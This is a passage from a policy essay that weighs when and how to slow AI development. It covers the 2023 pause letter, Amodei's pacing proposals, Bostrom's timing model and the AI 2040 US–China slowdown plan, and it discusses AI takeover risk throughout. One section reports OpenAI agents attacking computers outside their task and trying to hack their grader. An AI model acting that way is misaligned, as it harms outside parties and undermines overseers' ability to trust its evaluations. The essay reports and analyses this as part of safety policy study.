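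If China's chance instead stayed at 10 percent and the United States gained the difference, the first row would improve with each delay, to 88 percent in 2035 and 90 percent in 2045. This alone would raise Taylor's product for 2045 from 0.157 to 0.188, still below her figure for 2027. But both authors also expect Chinese dominance to make good values less likely. If the third and fourth rows in 2045 also rose to their 2035 levels, the product would be 0.305, slightly above the revised figure for 2035. This case is generous to 2045, since Taylor has other reasons for her low figures, but it shows that much of the pessimism about 2045 comes from assumptions about China.

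Those assumptions are open to question. Whether China will lead depends largely on when it can make its own advanced chips, and forecasts of that date differ by several years. Neither author argues in detail for the 50 percent chance that a victorious China would fall under the control of fewer than 20 people. MacAskill also notes, following Taylor, that a Chinese lead could have an advantage if AI produces dangerously persuasive ideas, because a state that controls information might protect people from them better than an open society could.

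The authors had expected later dates to score best, until they took account of China's growing chance of leading. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the earliest date first. Their main point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more in a world that would use its survival well.

By design, the products exclude the risk of AI takeover, although many people want a delay mainly to reduce that risk. The authors expect takeover to be less likely at later dates but do not put numbers on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding takeover is 70 percent in 2027, 80 percent in 2035 and 90 percent in 2045. Multiplying by these figures widens the lead of 2035 over 2027 on both authors' estimates. It also moves 2045 ahead of 2027 for MacAskill and nearly level with it for Taylor.

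### Arriving late and being made late

Taylor and MacAskill were asking which of several possible worlds people should prepare for, so their estimate is not advice to delay AI until 2035. In their 2035 scenario, AI happens to arrive then, perhaps because it was hard to build. They mention that the current approach might reach its limits and that investment might temporarily collapse.

If every improvement in AI turns out to be difficult and expensive, AI will arrive late and will probably also improve slowly after it arrives. But a delay caused by a government forbidding companies to train new models is no reason to expect slow improvement later, because the ban doesn't make the improvements any harder to find.

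The paper gives a second reason to expect slower progress after a late arrival. AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software can improve fastest, and AI will probably take over that work first. If the transition has not come by 2045, better software was presumably not enough to cause it, and the transition will have to wait for factories. After a deliberate pause, however, rapid progress through software might still be possible, and companies might also have years of accumulated chips to use.

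Taylor's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose governments delay AI from 2027 to 2035, and it then improves as fast as it would have in 2027. Suppose also that her figures for China hold, but the chance of extreme concentration under American dominance stays at 22 percent instead of falling to 10. The first row for 2035 then drops from 80 to about 73 percent and the product from 0.275 to 0.25, which is still better than the 0.21 for 2027. If the gains in values and reflection disappear as well, the product is 0.20, slightly worse than without the delay. The real value is probably between 0.20 and 0.25, because some of those gains come from slower progress and some from having eight more years to prepare.

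Most of the preparation would still happen if the delay were deliberate. Researchers would still have the extra years to study alignment, defences against pandemics and ways to prevent coups. Governments and companies would still get used to AI, provided that the law let them keep using existing models. Most of the drawbacks would also remain. The world would face another eight years of ordinary danger from war and disease, and a one-sided pause could raise China's chance of leading well above 30 percent.

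A deliberate delay looks better than a natural one in one respect. The best argument Forethought found against expecting AI takeover to become less likely with time was that a late transition might come from a new kind of AI that had not learned human values from human text. This is more likely if the delay happens because language models reach a dead end. If governments stopped language models while they were working well, companies would probably return to them afterwards, unless the pause lasted long enough for something else to replace them.

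Governments could also try to enforce a slow pace after the delay, but that pace would depend on rules that somebody could break or repeal, unlike a pace set by the difficulty of the research. Even a planned slowdown may not feel slow. In one that Rodriguez and Cox describe, only 8 percent of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The same confusion can make a deliberate delay look better than it is. If the United States and China agreed to wait until 2035 and things then went well, the reason might be less the wait than whatever had allowed them to agree. Two governments that trusted each other enough to inspect each other's data centres for eight years would also have had a better chance of a good outcome in 2027.

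## A six-month pause in 2023 and a slower pace in 2026

Taylor and MacAskill compared arrival dates eight or ten years apart, but most delays people have called for are much shorter. In March 2023, signatories to an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause. In September 2026, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from AI, although he thinks the earlier pause would have achieved little. He could be right about both, because what people can do with extra time depends on when they get it.

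### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said outsiders should be able to verify the pause, but did not suggest how. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale.

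Hundreds of people signed the open letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also signed. They wanted developers to use the six months to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, while policymakers sped up work on regulators and liability law. They therefore meant the delay to change the outcome by interrupting a race between companies and building institutions. A pause that did neither would only have postponed GPT-4's successors by half a year.

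No leading company announced a pause. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, governments began to treat AI more urgently, but companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

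The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

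He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, since some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult.
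3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei expects the extra time to change the outcome mainly through alignment research, because researchers can learn a lot from current models. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He says studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also wants more time for public debate about how society should use AI.

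### Could a pause in 2023 have built institutions?

Amodei's claim about 2023 concerns technical research, whereas the letter also asked for new rules and regulators. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 learned little about the hazards in seven months, but they agreed on a way to restart the work safely. AI developers might also have agreed on how to resume their work safely, even without dangerous models to study.

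In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If lawmakers are that slow, they need to start early.

But Congress had about 42 months between the letter and Amodei's essay, seven times as long as the proposed pause, and passed no law governing frontier AI. Another six months would probably not have changed that, because Congress lacked agreement more than time. Consensus was still hard to reach in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

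Early rules might also have become outdated. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress, some record-setting models of 2026 fell below that threshold. Trump had revoked the order by then.

Whether a six-month pause in 2023 would have helped depends on what makes governments act. If they act only after a scare, the pause would have delayed the scares along with the models, leaving no more time between the warning and the danger. If they mainly need years to write laws and train inspectors, it would have given them six more months. The record since 2023 fits the first description better, so Amodei is probably right that a pause would have achieved little by itself. His argument is a much weaker reason for not having started to build institutions in 2023,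 since that didn't require a pause.

### How long to wait, and when

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long it is best to wait before building superintelligence, considering only the interests of people already alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing and most diseases.

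Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

If waiting is possible, safety research can reduce the risk first. Write p₀ for the risk at the start and r for the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The best number of years to wait is then:

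t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes to zero or less, the model says to launch at once. Some of Bostrom's results are:

| Fall in risk each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
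| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These falls are proportional, so at 10 percent a year, a 20 percent risk drops to 18 percent after one year. When the risk is low, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a little over two percentage points, because about 2.5 percent of people die each year in the model.

That death rate is too high for short delays, so Bostrom's simple model overstates their harm. At 170,000 deaths a day, fewer than 1 percent of people die each year. The model uses 2.5 percent because it spreads deaths evenly over time, as if people of all ages were equally likely to die next year. With the true rate, which would rise slowly as today's population aged, a 20 percent risk that fell by a tenth each year would justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

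Bostrom's more detailed model allows the value of time to change. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess how AGI will behave. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, which gives them what he calls a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as the easy problems run out. In his examples, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes possible and at 25 percent a year for the next year, then much more slowly.

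On those figures, six months could be worth very different amounts:

| When the six months come | Fall in risk | A 20% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI, with risk falling 10% a year | 5% | 19% |
| Just after AGI becomes possible | 34% | 13% |
| More than six years later | 1% | 19.8% |

One example in Bostrom's model assumes that AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent. If nobody can change when AGI becomes possible, the best policy is to pause for 3.6 months once it does. If people can also choose how quickly to get there, the best policy is to reach AGI immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launch. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He treats an early delay as mostly postponing AGI while more people die, and a pause just before launch as a way to change the outcome by making the system safer.

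The rates are assumptions, so they illustrate the argument but don't prove it. Amodei's view of today's models gives some support to the idea of a windfall, because he also thinks researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. But he wants to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability, whereas Bostrom would often hurry to that point and stop there.

Amodei's plan seems safer if a system can do serious harm before launch. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers while their performance was still being evaluated. Bostrom's plan also requires that somebody can wait. He says any company's lead is only a few months, which might cover a pause of 3.6 months but not one of 1.3 years.

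### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some have appeared in earlier cases: work moves to less careful places, chips and methods accumulate and cause a sudden jump, or a temporary halt becomes permanent. He also warns that a national security exemption could push AI into military projects, and that the controls needed to enforce a ban could make governments more totalitarian.

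Two of his warnings apply to 2023. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have been useful. Even an unheeded call for a pause can discredit those who made it if no catastrophe follows. Something like this happened to Anthropic after it said in June 2026 that it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) replied that the same people had worried about GPT-2 in 2019, a model that now seems quaint. It added that a pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions.

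Bostrom thinks the risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. A leading company can pause without any new authority, but only until a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it may also continue after it is no longer needed, especially if a public campaign against AI brought it about. An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to move to, which is also why it could become permanent. He suggests a more modest option, in which the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

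Even a pause with an end date may not end on time. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps putting off getting in. Each new group of decision-makers might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, and he says in a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the planned analysis of their interests might never get done. In *Astronomical Waste*, where he did count them, he put safety far ahead of speed.

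In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds these disclaimers inadequate. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, and he worries that policymakers might take it literally. He also objects that most people care about future generations and would never accept a large chance of everyone's death in return for a very long life. At the least, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

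Haggstrom's complaint about future generations is the stronger one, because including them can reverse the result. Asking people for consent would not necessarily favour delay, since Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. But it would let them weigh the risk for themselves, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss asking them. For Haggstrom, a delay could change the outcome by changing who decides.

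### Reactions to Amodei's proposal

Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering slowing down. Gibson reports that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen the model's safeguards. Delaying the launch of a finished model does not stop a company from training the next one.

Trump took the opposite view of what a slowdown would change. He worried that it would make the outcome worse by putting China ahead of the United States. Amodei thinks the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, partly because he would keep the export controls on chips. This makes his plan easier to defend in Washington, but it also makes Beijing less likely to accept it, because Chinese officials already consider those controls illegitimate and could reasonably see the plan as containment.

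Others doubted that companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks regulation can change where technology leads by changing what companies find profitable. On this view, a slowdown run by the companies might postpone AI without changing their incentives.

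Some researchers saw little reason to slow down. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. Giansiracusa, another sceptic quoted there, expects AI simply to keep progressing. If they are right, a slowdown would mostly postpone AI's benefits.

Some people take a position in between and would restrict only the use of AI to design better AI. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* calls this use the biggest question in the debate. Limiting it could change the outcome by keeping development slow enough for people to check, and companies could still improve their models in other ways.

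### From promises to bills

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord was hardly a slowdown, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. It later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

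Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports his view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, but says that Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate and that the company's race to build superintelligence pushes others to race too.

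Congress had made little progress by mid-September. Senators had proposals for an AI "kill switch", a ban on superintelligence and a broader safety law, but no timetable for a vote, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. By early December there were three more comprehensive proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

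| Proposal | Main difference | What it would do to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Could delay a model judged dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Could delay releases, but sets no limit on capability growth |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

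The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposal, and one of its three sponsors is a Republican. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, that would be mid-2028, well after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a much more damaging incident. Passing the same law in 2024 would have helped, because inspectors could already have been at work when OpenAI's agents attacked.

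Talks with China have gone less far. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it would not limit which models either country's companies may train.

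## AI 2040: a plan to use ten years of delay to change the outcome

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down together for a decade. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would be a small step towards such an agreement. The plan's six authors think superintelligence could otherwise arrive in 2030, and they want the world to delay it until 2040, much longer than the extra year or two that Amodei has in mind.

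The plan is a year-by-year story in which the US government makes only good decisions and everyone else looks after their own interests. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the five authors who gave odds put the chance of this scenario happening at 3 to 15 percent. All five thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely course, at 25 to 50 percent.

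### What each step should change

| Step | Date in the scenario | Feature of the outcome it should change |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China agree to slow down together | 2029 | Which country dominates, and whether they fight over it |
| Each learns where the other's chips are | 2029 | Whether either can win by cheating |
| They raise a ceiling on AI ability together | 2030 to 2035, then a pause until 2040 | Whether AI systems do what people want |
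| Other countries and companies get access | From 2030 | How widely power is spread |
| Citizens receive a dividend | From 2032 | How well people live once AI does their jobs |
| AI systems take final control of weapons | About 2040 | Whether a war or a coup can undo the rest |

In the scenario, China accepts an American offer because it worries about lost jobs, rogue AI, and what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, adds in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an enforced tie suits the side that is losing.

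The two governments begin by making large owners of AI chips declare what they have bought. Inspectors check the declarations, and all new training stops in the meantime. Alexander says the authors expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the scenario, according to Hamamoto, about 1 percent are still hidden after the first year.

Each side also builds new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A country that broke the agreement would lose its own chips, which "AI 2040" calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

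Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Each country's regulators oversee its own companies. The companies must publish nearly all their research, which lets dozens of others catch up and lets outsiders check whether anyone has trained a model to secretly serve a particular person or group. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the countries stop raising the ceiling, which gives alignment research five years to catch up.

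Other governments join as observers who, as Alexander describes it, don't quite have a vote. They get access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The United States ends up with 35 percent of the world's computing power and robots, China with 20 percent and everyone else with 45 percent.

Fees on chips and robots pay for the dividend. In the current version, every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years, so the American payment grows from about 37 times theirs to more than 110 times. AI 2040 says this is not fair and calls it a concession to political reality.

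The last step of the plan is the hardest to undo. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but AI systems have the final say over things like nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. People gradually hand over more institutions until they can no longer take them back. They choose this lock-in after a decade of trying to make sure that the AI systems deserve that power.

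### How much better the outcome might be

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plan with the main alternatives. His estimates assume that the United States attempts each one from early 2029:

| Course | Time from AI that automates coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
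| Sabotaging China's AI to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| Slowing down through American regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| A short slowdown by the leading company | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| Racing | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland is not at all confident in the exact figures, but they show how he thinks the delay would help. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, his figures imply that 58 percent of worlds without a takeover turn out great under Plan A, compared with 40 percent after a race. Most of the fourfold improvement therefore comes from avoiding a takeover, and the rest from what people do afterwards.

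Time alone doesn't explain the ranking. Sabotage gains more time than American regulation but scores the same on the last measure, presumably because it could start a war and would give more power to fewer people.

### Why ten years and not fifty

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

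He also worries about hidden chips. A secret project could keep using them, and the authors calculate that it would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Training also gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Within a few decades a university's computers might be enough to build something dangerous, and inspectors could not find every machine of that size. Meanwhile the world would still be at risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent.

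The estimate for hidden chips depends on better methods staying scarce. If methods improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for recent models, a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need only a little over two years to match what all the chips could do at the start. The plan would therefore rely on bigger training runs instead of new methods, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw a method once people know it. This is in tension with publishing nearly all research, which a hidden project could also read. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its authors had different intuitions about hidden projects and are still quite uncertain.

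Together, these dangers imply a best length of delay. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from building superintelligence by more than the risk that waiting adds. As in Bostrom's model, the early years usually help most, while the danger of waiting stays level or grows.

Suppose that building superintelligence now would end in disaster half the time, and that each year of research removes 15 percent of the remaining risk. The table shows the chance of a good outcome if each year of waiting has its own chance of disaster:

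| Wait | 1% danger a year | 2% danger a year | 5% danger a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 74% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 years | 82% | 74% | 54% |
| 20 years | 80% | 65% | 35% |
| 50 years | 60% | 36% | 8% |

The best wait is about 13 years if the yearly danger is 1 percent, 9 years if it is 2 percent, and between 4 and 5 years if it is 5 percent. At 2 percent, waiting 50 years is worse than not waiting at all. These numbers are invented, and the calculation counts every collapse of the agreement as a disaster. That is too harsh, because a race that restarted after eight years would begin with eight years of safety research already done. Allowing for this would make the best wait longer. The best wait would be shorter if the yearly danger grew as training got cheaper.

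Bostrom limited the wait because people die in the meantime, but here the wait has a limit even for someone who doesn't care when the benefits arrive. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* makes a similar point about the years just before superintelligence, when early AI might make engineered pandemics more likely and nothing yet exists to stop them.

Once trustworthy AI systems control the weapons, each year of waiting should be less dangerous. Alexander would then let those systems take until 2100 to build superintelligence if they thought they needed that long. Even before the handover, he says, the authors would recommend a slower or faster pace if the evidence changed, so 2040 is better read as an estimate than a deadline.

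### What people would give up by waiting

Even with the slowdown, output in the scenario grows by about 50 percent in 2032, compared with about 3 percent in a normal American year. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a footnote in which world output apparently grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year.

If so, people would give up much less than ten years of progress. In the race scenario, AI overtakes the top experts in late 2030. Under Plan A, it matches them in 2035. If AI at that level is enough to cure most diseases, patients would wait nearly five years longer instead of ten. At the rate Barnett assumed, that would still mean almost half a billion deaths, minus the number of people weaker AI systems had saved in the meantime.

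If we count only people now alive, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about six percentage points to make up for those deaths. Lifland thinks it would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 47 points, so the plan would meet that threshold even if only a quarter of takeovers killed everyone. Someone who thinks a race has a 95 percent chance of avoiding takeover could not accept the plan on these grounds.

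Many readers don't believe the growth figures. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario includes 50 percent growth in a year, and noted that even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. If growth is slower because AI is less useful than the authors expect, people also lose less by waiting. It is worse for the plan if AI could do a great deal but the new rules stop people from using it.

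### Would either government sign?

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects dozens of objections. One commenter, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality with the United States but never an agreement that preserves American superiority. By that reasoning, China would reject the scenario's division of computing power, which gives the United States 35 percent and China 20. Another commenter, Prakash, expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find. But he says agreements between rivals often look impossible until they are signed, and he thinks both countries would gain so much from a deal that they might find terms they can accept.

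China may also see no need for a deal. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China is perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the plan's authors, replied that whichever side is falling behind will want an agreement more. This is probably true, but the other side has to want one too. If the American government expected China to make its own advanced chips by the late 2030s, it would have a good reason to fix the shares early, but the same expectation would give China a good reason to wait.

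The critique is more persuasive about disputes after the signing. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents settle the dispute by threatening each other over the phone. By then, either country could destroy much of the other's economy. The presidents would also have no evidence of real danger as clear as missiles on a radar screen, and would have to rely on experts who disagree.

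Kokotajlo answered that even this would be better than no agreement, and invited critics to propose better procedures. He may be right, but a government would surely want to see those procedures before putting its data centres within a rival's reach.

The authors have since suggested that the United States start by slowing its own companies. They argue that this would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because the American models available to distil would be less capable and fewer methods would leak. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race considerably.

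### If superintelligence is not coming

The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario very implausible because he does not think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, concedes that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Countries would then have accepted inspections, limits on research and a new dependence on their rivals to prevent something that was not going to happen.

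*AI 2040* gains some credibility from the record of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same authors. In August 2026, they estimated that AI was advancing 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. This is good evidence that progress is fast, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, isn't sure which side is right. He suggests that the two sides should agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make sceptics more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect the signs to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would keep their word, because he has watched AI pass many supposed red lines almost unnoticed.

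Governments could make some preparations without settling the argument. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres needs another one to two years of work. Paying for that work now would cost little if the sceptics are right and avoid a long wait if they are wrong.

### Two governments in charge of the chips

If most work passes through AI, anyone who can monitor the data centres can watch almost everything people do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan would reserve only the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide for use with a guarantee that nobody records what users ask, while a million times as many could run without that guarantee. The technology writer Ramez Naam believes the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals profoundly authoritarian.

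In reply to the critique, Kokotajlo said the plan would still work with far more private use. He thinks surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, since fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. He thinks only an indefinite halt might involve less surveillance. A commenter in the same discussion argued that any government able to carry out the plan would benefit more from doing so without the privacy protections.

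Kokotajlo's reply is fairly convincing about today's AI companies. They would keep building models but would have to publish their methods and would lose their lead to dozens of competitors. The reply is less convincing about the United States and China, which could rewrite the rules whenever they both agreed. The plan would give both governments ten secure years, and MacAskill thinks a regime could use that kind of start to entrench itself permanently. A reader of the authors' blog also asked why the US government would leave the companies in private hands after intervening this much.

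### The case for a firmer halt

People who think alignment is very hard object even to AI that equals the best human experts by 2035. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing AI systems. The ban would have no fixed end date, lasting until development could continue safely.

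A limit on operations alone would not hold for long. With methods improving sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. It requires monitoring any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, whereas the inspectors in *AI 2040* account for company holdings above about 2,800. A firmer halt would mean monitoring many more people and restricting what scientists may study.

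Nate Soares, who leads the institute, said he had never seen a better concrete vision of a positive future than Plan A. He still doubts it would work, because he expects people using AI to help with alignment research to settle on wrong answers. He hopes the attempt would produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to stop.

*AI 2040* says a halt might be better than its own plan, but recommends against one because it expects a halt to collapse into another race within a decade or so. Less safety research would have been done by then, since there would have been no new models to study. Europe's halt on genetically modified crops has lasted much longer, but those crops could not have given any country a decisive advantage over its neighbours.

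A longer delay is also more valuable to people who know how to use it. In a forum discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader wanted to use the extra decades to make people more intelligent, so that wiser generations could decide what to build. One author replied that a large worldwide increase in intelligence was very unlikely even in 60 years. Another participant proposed restricting the supply of chips while letting research continue, which might gain 15 to 30 years. The authors count this proposal among about five plans that could compete with theirs.

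A slowdown and a halt would both require governments to first find the chips and stop new training. Governments could therefore wait a year before choosing between them. By then, they would know more about how well the agreement was holding and how much researchers could learn from existing models, and could decide whether to raise the ceiling.
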